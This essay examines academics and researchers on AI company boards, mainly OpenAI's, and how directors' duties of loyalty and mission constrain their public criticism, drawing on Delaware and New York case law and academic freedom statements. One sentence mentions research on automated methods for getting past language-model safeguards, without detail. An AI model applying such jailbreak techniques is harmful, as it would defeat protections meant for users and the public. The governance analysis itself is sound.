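# Academics on AI Company Boards: Directors' Duties and the Freedom to Criticise in Public

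## Academics on AI company boards, and what independent criticism requires

A board of directors is the group of people ultimately responsible for how an organisation is run. Its members, the directors, choose and dismiss the chief executive, vote on the largest decisions and leave the daily work to managers. Most directors work elsewhere and come in for meetings. Each owes the organisation fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for another's benefit or for a set purpose, and not for oneself.

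Some directors of AI developers are also researchers who write and speak in public about the risks of AI. The two roles can conflict. A researcher who thinks a company is taking too much risk can ordinarily say so in print, which usually leads to debate. A director of the same company owes it loyalty, must keep its secrets and shares responsibility for what it does. If the organisation is a charity, the director must also keep it to its stated purpose, and that duty may sometimes favour speaking up. How much criticism a director can voice therefore depends on its content and on which organisation the director serves. The best-known cases all come from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, so the law of those two states matters most.

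### Three researchers at OpenAI

Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board in September 2021. She was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, and stayed on the board until 29 November 2023, according to the public database LittleSis. She lost her seat in the upheaval after the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Shortly before he was dismissed, Altman and Toner had reportedly discussed her paper criticising the timing of ChatGPT's release, according to the newspaper profile *Who is Helen Toner the Australian woman ousted from the board* (2024).

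Zico Kolter, a professor who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. He chairs its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which Fortune (2025) described as a panel of four with authority to halt the release of a new model.

Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. He researches AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, and led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021. He is not a university academic. He is executive director and president of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an independent nonprofit, and one of its three board members. On his website, he also describes himself as a technical adviser to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models.

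OpenAI recommended all three new directors partly for their knowledge of AI safety, including published work about what could go wrong with AI or how far the industry's precautions fell short. When Toner was appointed, Altman credited her with "an understanding of the global AI landscape with an emphasis on safety", and the company pointed to a CSET paper in which she and a co-author had called for new ways of testing AI models and for developers to share information about accidents (OpenAI, 2021). Kolter's listed achievements included his team's 2023 work on automated methods for getting past the safeguards of large language models (OpenAI, 2024). The OpenAI Foundation wrote that Christiano had been "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate", and that its governance was stronger with people who would challenge prevailing assumptions.

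A company probably also appoints a known critic because having one on the board reassures regulators, customers and its own staff, though it would be unlikely to say so in an announcement. The reassurance lasts only as long as outsiders believe that the critic would object to anything wrong in a way they could notice. A company that silenced such a director completely would therefore lose part of what it had gained from the appointment.

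Boards also recruit for other needs. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez, who runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the US financial company BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connected the appointments with a possible stock market listing in 2027.

### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI has two boards because it consists of two organisations. The OpenAI Foundation, the renamed nonprofit that OpenAI's founders set up in 2015, controls OpenAI Group PBC, a for-profit company. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company's conduct affects. OpenAI has had this structure since 28 October 2025, when it completed a reorganisation of its ownership after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California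 and Delaware. Toner sat on the board of the nonprofit, which at that time already controlled a for-profit subsidiary created in 2019.

The two present boards overlap almost entirely. OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight Foundation directors in mid-2026: Bret Taylor (who chairs both boards), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, Altman and Kolter. All but Kolter were also directors of the PBC. Vélez and Vince then joined both boards, as the OpenAI Foundation announced, and Christiano joined only the Foundation's. By these announcements, the Foundation has eleven directors, nine of whom are also directors of the PBC.

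Kolter and Christiano are the exceptions. Each is a non-voting observer at the PBC, which means he attends its board meetings but is not a director of the company. Press reports have sometimes got this wrong. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* put Christiano on the boards of "both OpenAI and its nonprofit". The Foundation's notice lists him as a director of the nonprofit and an observer at the PBC, and Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, also wrote that he was joining the nonprofit's board.

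A director of the PBC has to consider its shareholders, whereas Kolter and Christiano owe their directors' duties to a charity. As observers, though, they sit in while the company's directors discuss its business, so they learn much that outsiders do not know.

OpenAI had promised that, within a year of the reorganisation, a second director would join Kolter in serving only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment brought the number to two some weeks before the deadline. But OpenAI had said that a director would "transition" to this position, which suggests that someone would give up a seat on the PBC's board. Christiano never had one, so his appointment did not make that board any smaller.

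The Foundation has formal power over the PBC's board. It appoints every director, and OpenAI states that it can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, adds that the Foundation's right to appoint directors is exclusive but its right to remove them is not, so someone else can remove them too. The Foundation is also limited as an outside check because nine of its eleven directors sit on the PBC's board. If the Foundation wanted to replace that whole board, those nine would have to consider their own removal.

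### The professor as public critic

In the United States, the classic account of a professor's right to speak out is the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) negotiated with an association of colleges. More than 250 academic and professional associations have ratified it, according to the AAUP's *Academic Freedom Field Guide*. The statement covers research, teaching and what the AAUP calls "extramural utterances", meaning what professors say in public outside their academic work.

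Its rule on public speech is that professors who speak or write as citizens "should be free from institutional censorship or discipline". In return, they should be accurate, show restraint, respect other people's opinions and make every effort to indicate that they are not speaking for the university. In 1964 an AAUP committee strengthened the protection by stating that an opinion a professor expresses as a citizen cannot be grounds for dismissal unless it clearly shows that the professor is unfit for the post. The committee thought that such opinions rarely bear on fitness.

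The statement bases the rule on the view that universities exist for the common good, which depends on the free search for truth, and not to advance the interest of the teacher or the institution. A professor who embarrasses the university may therefore still be doing the job properly. A director, by contrast, is there to serve the organisation's interest. The duty of loyalty requires a director to act in good faith for the organisation and not to put other interests ahead of it.

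The AAUP's protection also largely excludes board service, because it restrains only universities. If Kolter published an article that annoyed Carnegie Mellon, punishing him for it would violate the AAUP's statement. But the statement places no obligation on OpenAI, which could ask him to resign from its board without affecting his professorship. The statement is not a statute, so it has force only where a university has written it into its rules or contracts, and moral authority elsewhere.

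A note to the statement extends the word "teacher" to investigators who are attached to an academic institution but do no teaching, so it would seem to cover a researcher in Toner's position at Georgetown. It would not cover Christiano, since ARC is not an academic institution. This may matter less than it appears to, because he runs the organisation that employs him and it is hard to see who at ARC would discipline him for an opinion. But he still lacks the professional norm, since no body of colleagues has declared in advance that public criticism is part of his role and that he ought to be free to offer it.

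New Zealand has gone further and put the critic's role into law. The *Education and Training Act 2020* lists five characteristics of universities, the last of which is that "they accept a role as critic and conscience of society". The AAUP's text permits professors to criticise in public, whereas the Act makes criticism part of what defines a university. The Act also defines academic freedom to include the freedom of staff and students, within the law, to question received wisdom and to state controversial or unpopular opinions. Since November 2025 it has required each university's council to protect and promote that freedom.

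An amendment of the same month, however, requires every university to adopt a statement on freedom of expression. One principle the statement must respect is that a university should not, in its own name, publicly take sides on questions with no direct bearing on its work. If universities keep quiet on most subjects, the role of critic and conscience falls mainly to the individual people in them.

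The words "within the law" are an important limit on this freedom. The University of Auckland's *Freedom of expression and academic freedom in New Zealand* states that the university's members must also comply with privacy laws and their contractual obligations. On that reading, an Auckland professor who had promised a company confidentiality would have to keep the promise, even when acting as a critic and conscience. None of OpenAI's directors holds office under New Zealand's Act, but the American text has the same gap. Both texts protect academics against their university without releasing them from duties they have accepted elsewhere.

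### What makes a critic independent

The word "independent" causes some confusion because in corporate governance it means, roughly, that a director does not work for the company and has no tie to it strong enough to sway his or her judgement. In mid-2026, OpenAI described seven of its Foundation's eight directors as independent, all except Altman. The term refers to independence from management, but a public critic needs to be independent of the whole organisation, which directors cannot fully be because they help govern it.

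It helps to split the critic's independence into three parts: freedom to speak, absence of a stake, and being believed.

Freedom to speak means that no law, contract or threat prevents people from saying what they think. Fiduciary duties limit this freedom, and a non-disclosure agreement (a contract that forbids revealing specified information) may limit it too. Tenure protects it against one threat, the loss of an academic job. Limits can also be unwritten, as when a director with every legal right to publish a criticism holds back for fear of losing the board seat. The director may have an honest reason for holding back, since a vote on the safety committee could do more good than an article.

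Someone without a stake neither gains nor loses from the company's fortunes or from the outcome of the argument about it. The obvious kind of stake is financial, and it need not come from the company itself. Kolter lists on his website, besides his professorship and his OpenAI seat, posts as a chief expert at the engineering firm Bosch and as co-founder and chief technical adviser of Gray Swan AI, an AI security company. Gray Swan presumably does better when AI developers and their customers take security seriously, so he has some financial interest in the subject on which he advises OpenAI and speaks in public. He discloses this interest, and having it is not evidence that it has influenced him. The AAUP's statement covers a similar situation, saying that research done for money should be based on an understanding with the university.

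Directors also have other stakes in the company. When the reorganisation closed, the Foundation held 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a warrant (a right to receive more shares) that pays off if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Even a Foundation director who owns no shares therefore governs a charity whose resources for doing good rise and fall with the company's value. Reputation matters too, because an SSC member who declares OpenAI's precautions inadequate is judging their own committee, which few people enjoy doing.

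Neither a contract nor a clear conscience can make an audience believe a director. Listeners may discount a director's praise of the company as loyalty. They may give a director's criticism more weight than an outsider's, since the director risks more by making it and knows more about the company. A director's silence is harder to interpret than an outside professor's. A professor who says nothing about a new model most likely had nothing to say, but the public cannot tell whether a silent director agrees with the company or is obliged to stay quiet. Christiano tried to prevent one such misreading when he joined, by writing that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

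Being free to criticise a company and having no financial stake in it are separate conditions. A tenured professor who owns a large block of a company's shares is free to criticise it but may persuade nobody. A former employee who has sold every share still cannot criticise the company if they signed a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids even true criticism based on public facts. These problems need different remedies, because selling shares does not release a person from a contract, and ending a contract does not restore the public's trust.

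### Four kinds of statement

A director's duties affect some statements more than others. In a hypothetical case, Ruth Amsel, a professor of computer science, sits on the board of an AI developer called Tarn. She might make four kinds of statements.

1. **General views on AI risk and policy.** Amsel writes in a newspaper that governments should require outside tests of the most capable AI models before release. She does not mention Tarn.
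2. **Criticism of the company from public facts.** Tarn's website shows that it released a model on 3 March and published the safety report for it on 24 March. Amsel posts that the report should have come first.
3. **Accounts of board deliberations.** Amsel tells a podcast that Tarn's board argued over the release date and that two directors wanted to wait for the report.
4. **Other non-public facts.** Amsel tells a journalist that in February Tarn's testers got the model to write working code for a cyberattack, and that the company left this result out of the report.

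These statements differ mainly in where their information comes from, rather than in how harsh they are. Even a scathing version of Amsel's post about the dates would rest on two pages that anyone can read, while her podcast remark would reveal what her colleagues said in private even if it flattered them.

Accounts of deliberations and other non-public facts both come from inside the company, but the reasons for keeping them private differ. Directors who expect to be quoted will talk less frankly, and a board that cannot talk frankly governs badly. That argument applies to the quarrel over the release date but not to the February test, which Tarn might want to keep quiet for good reasons (the details could help an attacker) or bad ones. An authority may also need to know about a hidden danger, and the law protects some reports of that kind when they go to the right recipient.

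The categories in the list are not always easy to separate. Amsel may have noticed the gap between 3 March and 24 March only because the board had spent an hour on it. Every fact in her post is public, but her choice of that fact from the hundreds on Tarn's website hints at what worries people inside the company. Even the newspaper article can give such a hint. If she writes that no AI developer is ready for the models now in training, many readers will take it as news about Tarn, whether or not she had Tarn in mind. They would not read the same sentence that way if it came from a professor with no board seat.

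## The duty of loyalty and criticism of one's own company

Directors of a Delaware company owe it two main duties, care and loyalty. Under the duty of care, they should inform themselves and think before they vote. The duty of loyalty concerns whose interests they serve. If Amsel votes to release Tarn's model without opening the safety report, she may have failed in care. If she votes for the release because she secretly owns shares in a firm that will profit from it, she has failed in loyalty, even if she read the report closely.

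A Delaware company's charter can spare directors from paying damages for carelessness, but it cannot do so for disloyalty, as the corporate lawyer Steven Haas points out in *Delaware Court Finds Dissident Director Breached Duty of Loyalty*. A board that wants to threaten a critic therefore has good reason to call the criticism disloyal.

Some judges have described loyalty very broadly. In *Guth v. Loft* (1939), which Delaware judges still cite, the state's Supreme Court told directors to protect the corporation and "to refrain from doing anything that would work injury" to it, in a passage that the law firm Morris James quotes. Read literally, this would rule out a newspaper article that made customers nervous. McCarter & English's *Chancery Upholds and Emphasizes Distinction Between Fiduciary and Personal Misconduct* defines the duty more narrowly, as a guard against self-dealing, transactions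 in which a director has a conflict of interest, and bad faith, which includes acting with actual intent to harm the company and deliberately neglecting one's duties. This definition does not list honest criticism based on public facts.

The broad and narrow versions of the duty partly serve different purposes. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* explains that Delaware law separates the standard of conduct, which is how directors ought to behave, from the standard of review, which is the test a court applies when somebody sues. The broad 1939 language describes the conduct judges hope for, and a director can fall short of it without losing a lawsuit.

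### Shocking Technologies v. Michael

*Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael* (Noble, 2012) contains the most detailed Delaware discussion of a director in conflict with his own board. Noble was a judge (vice chancellor) of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company disputes without a jury.

Shocking Technologies was a San Jose start-up developing materials to protect electronic devices from static electricity. Its revenue in 2011 was under $300,000. Simon Michael, who ran an investment fund, had put millions of dollars into it and had sat on its board since 2009. In August 2011 he objected when the founder and chief executive, Lex Kosowsky, asked for 1.25 million share options, twice the previous year's award. Michael thought that Kosowsky dominated the board and that investors in Michael's classes of shares, who had supplied about 60% of the capital, deserved more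 than one of its six seats.

Shocking was running out of cash. Littelfuse, a maker of surge-suppression products, held warrants to buy another $3 million of Shocking's shares by 5 December 2011, and the company apparently had no plan to replace that money if Littelfuse declined. Michael saw an opportunity in this, and in an email to a fellow investor he described what he called his "big Stick" approach. He predicted that Kosowsky would throw a fit and then "compromise to keep the company funded".

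On 28 November, Michael told a special meeting of shareholders that Kosowsky controlled the board, that nobody held management to account and that the company was alienating important partners. In repeated telephone calls, Michael also told Paul Dickinson of Littelfuse that Littelfuse had the leverage to get better terms, urged him to ask for a board seat, and revealed that no other investor was likely to come forward. People around the company had generally believed that two other investors were still interested. Noble concluded that Michael was trying to stop Littelfuse from using its warrants, so that the shortage of cash would force the board to give in.

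Noble found no disloyalty in what Michael told the shareholders. Such remarks might be wrong, he wrote, but courts are badly placed to judge that kind of debate. Michael's dealings with Littelfuse did breach his duty of loyalty, because he had tried to deprive the company of money it needed to survive and had given confidential information to a party that was bargaining against it.

Michael argued that he had accepted short-term pain for long-term gain. Noble agreed that a loyal director may support a policy that hurts the company at first, and admitted that he could not say exactly where the limit lay. But a plan that might have destroyed the company was well beyond it. Michael had mixed motives, and Noble doubted that his defence would have succeeded even if they had been purer.

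Noble tried to prevent the ruling from being used to suppress dissent. He wrote that a board majority "may not muzzle a minority board member" merely because it dislikes what she says, and that criticising the majority is not necessarily criticising the company. A dissenting director has "significant freedom" to contest the majority's decisions, and she may take her concerns to fellow shareholders. Michael's audience on 28 November was the company's shareholders, and Noble did not say that a director may also go to a newspaper. A judge who followed him would still have to decide whether the same freedom covers statements to the general public.

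The company won no damages. Michael's plan had failed because Littelfuse used its warrants on time. Dickinson had also been considering a further investment of perhaps $10 million to $15 million, but dropped the idea after the shareholders' meeting because he found Michael a distraction. Michael's open dissent probably cost the company more than his disloyal telephone calls did, but Noble awarded no damages for it because dissenting was not a breach of duty. Littelfuse did invest $10 million in April 2012, on terms favourable to itself, but by then Michael's information was out of date and Dickinson had worked out for himself how badly the company needed money.

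Noble also declined to make Michael pay the company's legal fees, partly because a majority could use the risk of such bills to intimidate an "inconvenient and annoying director into silence".

### What a vacated decision is still worth

On 29 May 2015 the Court of Chancery vacated (set aside) the decision under its Rule 60. The legal blog Delaware Litigation called this an unusual step. The finding that Michael was disloyal has had no legal effect since then, and a lawyer who cites the case has to say that the court withdrew it.

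Vacating a decision is different from reversing it. According to Fox Rothschild's *Court Vacates Memorandum Opinion Under Rule 60(b)* (2015), a party in Delaware can ask a court to vacate a decision when events outside the party's control have thwarted it, usually by removing its chance to appeal. The Delaware Court of Chancery refused Tyson Foods' January 2002 request because Tyson's own tactical choice had made the dispute moot. In another case, the Delaware Supreme Court thought it unjust to leave a ruling in place when the other side had paid the disputed legal fees nine days before the hearing, which left nothing to appeal. If Michael's case followed this pattern, as seems likely, the court's reason for vacating the decision was not that it had come to think Noble was wrong.

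Judges can therefore still find the reasoning persuasive as an experienced judge's account of how older principles apply to a dissenting director. Those principles, including the one from 1939, do not depend on this case. But no judge has to follow Noble, and the ruling was narrow even while it stood. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains A Director's Duty Of Loyalty* observed that the information Michael leaked was not about any wrongdoing, so the case offers little guidance on a director who exposes wrongdoing.

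Later Delaware rulings bear on public dissent only indirectly. The most useful is *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026), which concerns Market Basket, a family-owned grocery chain in New England. Three outside directors suspended and then dismissed its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, whose supporters ran a social media campaign that ridiculed the directors. Vice Chancellor Laster found that the three directors had acted in good faith. He did not have to decide whether the campaign was disloyal, but his account of good faith matters to the general argument against directors who criticise their companies.

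### Is criticism disloyal because it costs the company money?

In 2006 a committee of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), an organisation best known for defending free speech, proposed that its own directors should not publicise their disagreements with the board. There was always a material prospect, the committee wrote, that airing them would hurt the ACLU's "public support and fund-raising", according to Reason's *ACLU's Gag Reflex When It Comes To Criticism*. Applied to a company, the argument goes like this:

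1. A director must advance the company's interests and must not harm them.
2. The company's interests lie in its financial value.
3. A director's public criticism lowers that value.
4. So a director who criticises the company in public is disloyal.

The third premise is often true, at least for a while, though not always. Investors dislike quarrels, as Dickinson's change of mind showed, and a director's complaint carries more weight than a stranger's. But if Amsel's post about the late safety report leads Tarn to publish the next one on time, the company may avoid a lawsuit or a lost contract that would have cost far more than the embarrassment.

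The second premise ignores the long term. Laster quoted an earlier decision that allows directors to act on what they honestly believe will maximise a company's long-term value. One of the Market Basket directors would rather have gone without favourable publicity. He thought it was good for the value of the shares but would strengthen a chief executive whose resistance to oversight endangered the business. Laster accepted this as the kind of trade-off that independent directors are there to make. By the same reasoning, Amsel's post could be loyal even if it loses Tarn a customer this month, as long as she honestly believes the company will be worth more in ten years if it stops releasing models before their safety reports. Directors of a PBC must also weigh its stated public benefit, and a charity's purpose changes the duty further.

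The first premise is sound as a general aim, but it cannot mean that every act that costs the company money is disloyal. Noble did not hold the lost investment against Michael. In *Brola v. Lundgren*, Will (2025) dismissed a claim that a director had been disloyal by sexually harassing two employees, although the company had to pay for what he did. Will treated the harassment as personal misconduct, not as an abuse of the director's corporate office. Neither case was about criticism, but if harm to the company were enough by itself, Will could not have dismissed the claim. The head of the same court rebuked Will's decision in a later case about the estate agency company eXp World, and Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *When Does an Officer's Sexual Harassment of Employees Constitute a Fiduciary Breach?* describes the court's position as in flux.

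The argument therefore fails as a general rule. A company that called a particular criticism disloyal would also have to show that the director was serving another interest, meant to harm the company, misused its secrets, or could foresee damage so serious that no good intention could outweigh it.

The last of these should worry even an honest critic. Suppose Tarn will run out of money on Friday unless one investor signs, and Amsel publishes her post on Thursday, hoping to frighten the investor off until the board changes its release policy. Even though every fact in the post is public and she sincerely wants a safer company, her plan looks much like Michael's. It would be hard to call the same post disloyal if she had published it in an ordinary week.

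Defenders of boardroom discretion can reasonably reply that Laster was judging decisions made by a board majority. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess such decisions when the directors have no conflict of interest and act in good faith. A director who posts on her own has not made a board decision, so she cannot count on the same protection. Delaware law gives the power to run a company to its board as a body, and a director who dislikes a policy, unlike an outside critic, has a vote and direct access to the people who can change it. On this view, she ought to try to persuade them before criticising the policy in public, because they may know something she does not and can correct a mistake without alarming customers.

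This is a strong reason to raise concerns in the boardroom first, but it does not settle what a director should do after she has lost the argument there. Michael had emailed his fellow directors, spent five hours with Kosowsky and asked for a special board meeting, which the company at first refused. When the board did meet, it achieved little, and he called the shareholders together only after that. Noble did not require him to stay quiet afterwards. Trying colleagues first probably makes later public criticism easier to defend as an act of good faith. It is less useful when time is short. If Tarn plans to release another model next week, a director who waits for the next quarterly meeting has in effect let the release go ahead.

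### Loyalty and the four kinds of statement

Amsel's article calling for outside tests raises the least difficulty. The law she wants might cost Tarn money, but it would apply to every developer. She doesn't gain from it at Tarn's expense, though she would if she secretly owned a testing company.

Her post about the safety report bases its criticism on public facts, so whether it is loyal depends on her purpose and the damage she could foresee. If she wants Tarn to publish its reports on time and is not trying to disrupt an urgent financing, she is probably not breaching her duty, though no Delaware judge has clearly assured directors of this. If a rival developer paid her to write the post, she is plainly in breach.

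The podcast remark about the board's argument is riskier, because Amsel is using what she learned as a director. Noble wrote that internal disagreement does not generally entitle a dissenter to release confidential information. The harm may be smaller here because podcast listeners are not negotiating with Tarn the way Littelfuse was with Shocking, but she has still disclosed something her colleagues told her in confidence.

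When she tells a journalist about the February test, she also discloses a secret, and it could damage Tarn much more than Michael's leak. But unlike his leak, it concerns a danger that the company has hidden from the public. Her legal position then depends heavily on whether she tells an authority or the press.

### Reprimand, exclusion and non-renewal

A director who criticises the company publicly faces less risk from the courts than from fellow directors. Lawsuits over disloyalty are slow and hard to win, and Michael, who lost his case, owed only court costs. A board also cannot easily get a court to remove a critic. In April 2012, earlier in Michael's case, the Delaware Court of Chancery doubted that it had any power to remove a disloyal director beyond what statute gives it. According to Morris James, the statute requires a criminal conviction or a previous judgment of disloyalty.

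Board members can reprimand a colleague without going to court. Todd Zywicki, a law professor at George Mason University, joined the board of Dartmouth College in 2005, having run on a free speech platform, according to FIRE, a group that campaigns for free speech. In a conference speech in October 2007, he criticised the college and called one of its former presidents "truly evil". The college's alumni council voted 62 to 1 to condemn his remarks (Dartmouth Alumni Council, 2007). The board reprimanded him in January 2008, and in April 2009 it denied him a second term while re-electing the six other trustees up for renewal, according to The Dartmouth's *Board votes not to reelect Zywicki '88* (2009).

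It is hard to know how much the speech contributed, because Zywicki had also supported a lawsuit against the college and the board did not clarify the matter. In The Dartmouth's *Hang one, warn a thousand* (2009), a fellow trustee wrote that the vote was secret, that Zywicki had been offered the chance to resign beforehand, and that he heard of his removal in a hallway without being given reasons. The chairman also declined to discuss the reasons publicly, citing the confidentiality of trustees' discussions, according to The Dartmouth's *Alumni reaction split on Zywicki '88 vote* (2009). The Dartmouth's *In violation of a trustee's duty* (2007) made the serious point that Zywicki could have said what he liked as a private person, but had accepted the board's guidelines for trustees' conduct when he joined. A board can ask its members to agree to more restraint than the legal duty of loyalty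 requires.

A board can also sanction a director more quietly, by excluding him from its deliberations. The three Market Basket directors formed a committee of themselves and gave it the full powers of the board, which shut out their colleague Bill Shea for five months. Laster called taking part in a board's deliberations a director's "most fundamental right", and said that excluding someone out of mere animus could be bad faith. He allowed this exclusion because the three rationally believed that Shea would pass information to the chief executive. An AI company's board could give a similar reason for keeping an outspoken director out of discussions of an unreleased model, and the reason would be more convincing if that director had leaked before. Laster added that a long exclusion, by a committee doing most of the board's work, would be harder to justify.

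Delaware law also limits non-renewal somewhat, mainly by restricting what the company can say about it. In *Sherwood v. Chan Tze Ngon* (2011), a board dropped a dissident from its list of candidates and told shareholders that his disruptive behaviour was the only reason. As Haas recounts, the court thought he had a plausible claim that this was misleading, because shareholders might feel differently about a tactless advocate of a policy than about a belligerent colleague. The court did not say that the board had to nominate him again.

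The ACLU's experience suggests that dropping a formal rule against criticism may not help the critics much. An ACLU committee had proposed that a director could disagree publicly with a policy "but may not criticize the ACLU board and staff", according to The New York Sun's *A Rebellion Grows Within the ACLU After 'Earthquake'*. JURIST's *New York AG office warns ACLU not to limit board members' speech* (2006) reported that a lawyer in the New York attorney general's office informally warned against the plan. The committee withdrew it that July because it might have "some chilling effect" on directors' dissent, as the ACLU's president put it in UPI's *ACLU withdraws from muzzling its board* (2006). The ACLU kept its confidentiality rules.

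The ACLU voted a vocal dissident, Michael Meyers, off its board and later voted off another critic, named Brittain. Brittain lost his seat even though he had rarely spoken to the press and had mostly kept his objections to board meetings and online discussions among directors, according to The New York Sun's *ACLU Votes Out Another Board Member Who Clashed With Leaders*. Defenders of boardroom discretion recommend roughly that approach.

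## The duty to a nonprofit's mission, compared with duties on for-profit boards

Directors of nonprofits such as the ACLU and Dartmouth College must keep the organisation to its stated purpose, a duty that Michael did not have at Shocking Technologies. This gives a critic on a nonprofit board an extra defence. If the organisation is drifting from its purpose, objecting may be part of a director's job, and colleagues who would prefer silence may be neglecting theirs.

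### The Manhattan hospital case

In 1999 the board of the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital wanted to sell almost everything the hospital owned. Its land was valuable, and the board planned to spend the proceeds on running neighbourhood clinics, a different mission from the hospital's. Under New York law a charity needs a court's permission for such a sale. The terms must be fair and the sale must promote the charity's purposes (Fried, 1999, *In the Matter of Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital*).

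Fried refused permission. According to LexPlug's case summary, *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital v. Spitzer*, he held that a board may sell off its assets to pay for a new mission only as a carefully chosen last resort, and not because its property is valuable. About half a dozen buyers were interested in taking over the hospital or merging with it. Healio's *Judge preserves MEETH's charitable mission* (2000) reported that the board now had to consider all the offers and choose the one that best reflected the charitable mission.

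Fried wrote that a charity's directors must "ensure that the mission of the charitable corporation is carried out", and that this had been called the duty of obedience, according to *Nonprofit Governance*, an outline for lawyers who advise charities. The name is a little misleading, because directors owe this obedience to the charity's purpose, not to the chair or the majority. A director may therefore fulfil the duty while voting against everyone else on the board.

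Fried sat on a New York trial court, so his ruling does not bind judges in Delaware or California. The case was also about selling property and involved no dispute over a public statement. Still, Fried overruled a board's judgement about what was best for its organisation, which Delaware judges rarely do when a company's directors have no conflict of interest. His doubts about the motives of the trustees and their advisers, which Healio also reported, may have made that easier.

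### A separate duty or part of loyalty?

The American Law Institute's *Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* (2021), the most authoritative recent statement of the law, treats fidelity to the mission as part of the duty of loyalty. It is a Restatement, a summary of the law by judges, lawyers and academics that courts often follow but do not have to. Under it, a director must act in good faith and have reasonable grounds for thinking that an action serves "the best interests of the charity in light of its purposes". That wording appears in *Fiduciaries, Constituencies, and the Duty of Loyalty in Modern Nonprofits* (Aprill and Horwitz, 2025). Horwitz led the drafting of the Restatement.

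Lawyers disagree much more about the label "duty of obedience" than about the substance of the duty. *Nonprofit Governance* notes that an earlier draft by the institute deliberately avoided the term but still required directors to see that the charity's assets went to its stated purposes. The State Bar of Michigan says that courts seldom mention a duty of obedience, and that it is unclear whether it belongs under loyalty, good faith or somewhere else.

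Whether obedience is a separate duty from loyalty affects how a critic can argue. If it were separate, a board could accuse an outspoken director of breaching one duty while trying to honour the other. On the Restatement's view the two cannot conflict, because loyalty to a charity includes loyalty to its purposes. Commentary to the Restatement, which Nonprofit Law Blog's *Restatement of the Law* quotes, describes the duties as owed "to the charity's purposes rather than to a specific person or persons".

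The argument that public criticism is disloyal because it costs the organisation money assumes that an organisation's interests lie in its financial value. This is roughly true of a company, at least over the long term, but false of a charity, for which money is only a means to its purpose. *What Directors Need to Know About the Duty of Obedience* (Wilkes, 2022) makes the same contrast by comparing charities to trusts, which exist to carry out somebody's stated wishes.

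If Tarn, Ruth Amsel's AI developer, were a charity set up to make AI safe, her post about the late safety report might cost it a large donation. But she could argue that late safety reports defeat Tarn's purpose, whatever they do to its income, whereas on a company's board she would have to argue that publishing reports on time will make Tarn worth more in the end.

Two limits apply. First, a director's belief must be objectively reasonable as well as sincere, so she could not rely on the mission to justify acting on a hunch that every new model would cause a catastrophe. Second, money still matters as a means to the mission. A bankrupt charity can usually do little to advance its purpose, so a board can fairly ask whether a critic has considered the financial risk.

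Aprill and Horwitz say that a charity's governing documents may modify its directors' fiduciary duties but may not cancel them. A code of conduct could therefore ask directors to raise concerns with the board before going to a newspaper, but it could not instruct them to put the organisation's reputation ahead of its purpose.

### Whom each post serves, and who can sue

People in and around AI developers' boardrooms have different duties, and the differences matter most between a charity's directors and those of a public benefit corporation (PBC). Section 365 of title 8 of the Delaware Code requires a PBC's directors to balance several interests. Under a neighbouring section, only shareholders can enforce this duty, not the members of the public who are supposed to benefit. Those shareholders must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million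 if that is less.

Anthropic is also a Delaware PBC, but unusually, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust choose a majority of its directors. The trust is a purpose trust, meaning it serves a stated aim rather than named beneficiaries. Its aim is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Lawyers who helped design the trust wrote in 2023 that Anthropic could sue to enforce it, as could groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough.

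| Post | Whom or what the holder serves | Who can sue | What follows for public criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity director | The charity, in light of its purposes | The charity and the attorney general; in California, also a fellow director or an officer | The director can defend criticism as service to the purpose, even if it costs money |
| Ordinary corporate director | The company and its shareholders | The company, or shareholders on its behalf | The director needs to connect the criticism with the company's long-term value |
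| PBC director | A balance of shareholders, people affected and the stated benefit | The company; for the balance, only shareholders with a large enough stake | The stated benefit is a further justification, but nobody outside can insist that the director speak |
| Non-voting observer | Usually whoever sent the observer; no director's duty to the company observed | The company, if the observer breaks a contract with it | Freedom depends mainly on the wording of that contract |
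| Trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trust's purpose | Anthropic, and qualifying groups of its shareholders | The purpose can support criticism of Anthropic, though Anthropic is among those who can sue |

The people who can sue a director are generally unlikely to do so because the director said too little in public. A shareholder might complain that a PBC director's public remarks damaged the company, but seems less likely to sue because the director failed to warn the public about a model that was selling well. As of May 2025, no court had ever held a Delaware PBC liable for failing to pursue its mission, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. A director who wants to speak out can therefore cite the PBC's public benefit, but it puts little pressure on directors who would rather stay quiet.

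Kolter and Christiano hold two of these posts at once, as directors of a charity and observers at the company it controls. Some universities similarly let students attend board meetings as non-voting observers, so that the board hears from students while its voting members remain responsible for the university's purposes. Aprill and Horwitz describe how Cooper Union, a college in New York, requires its student representative to sign a confidentiality agreement and leave certain discussions. They warn that even a person without a vote can distort a board's decisions.

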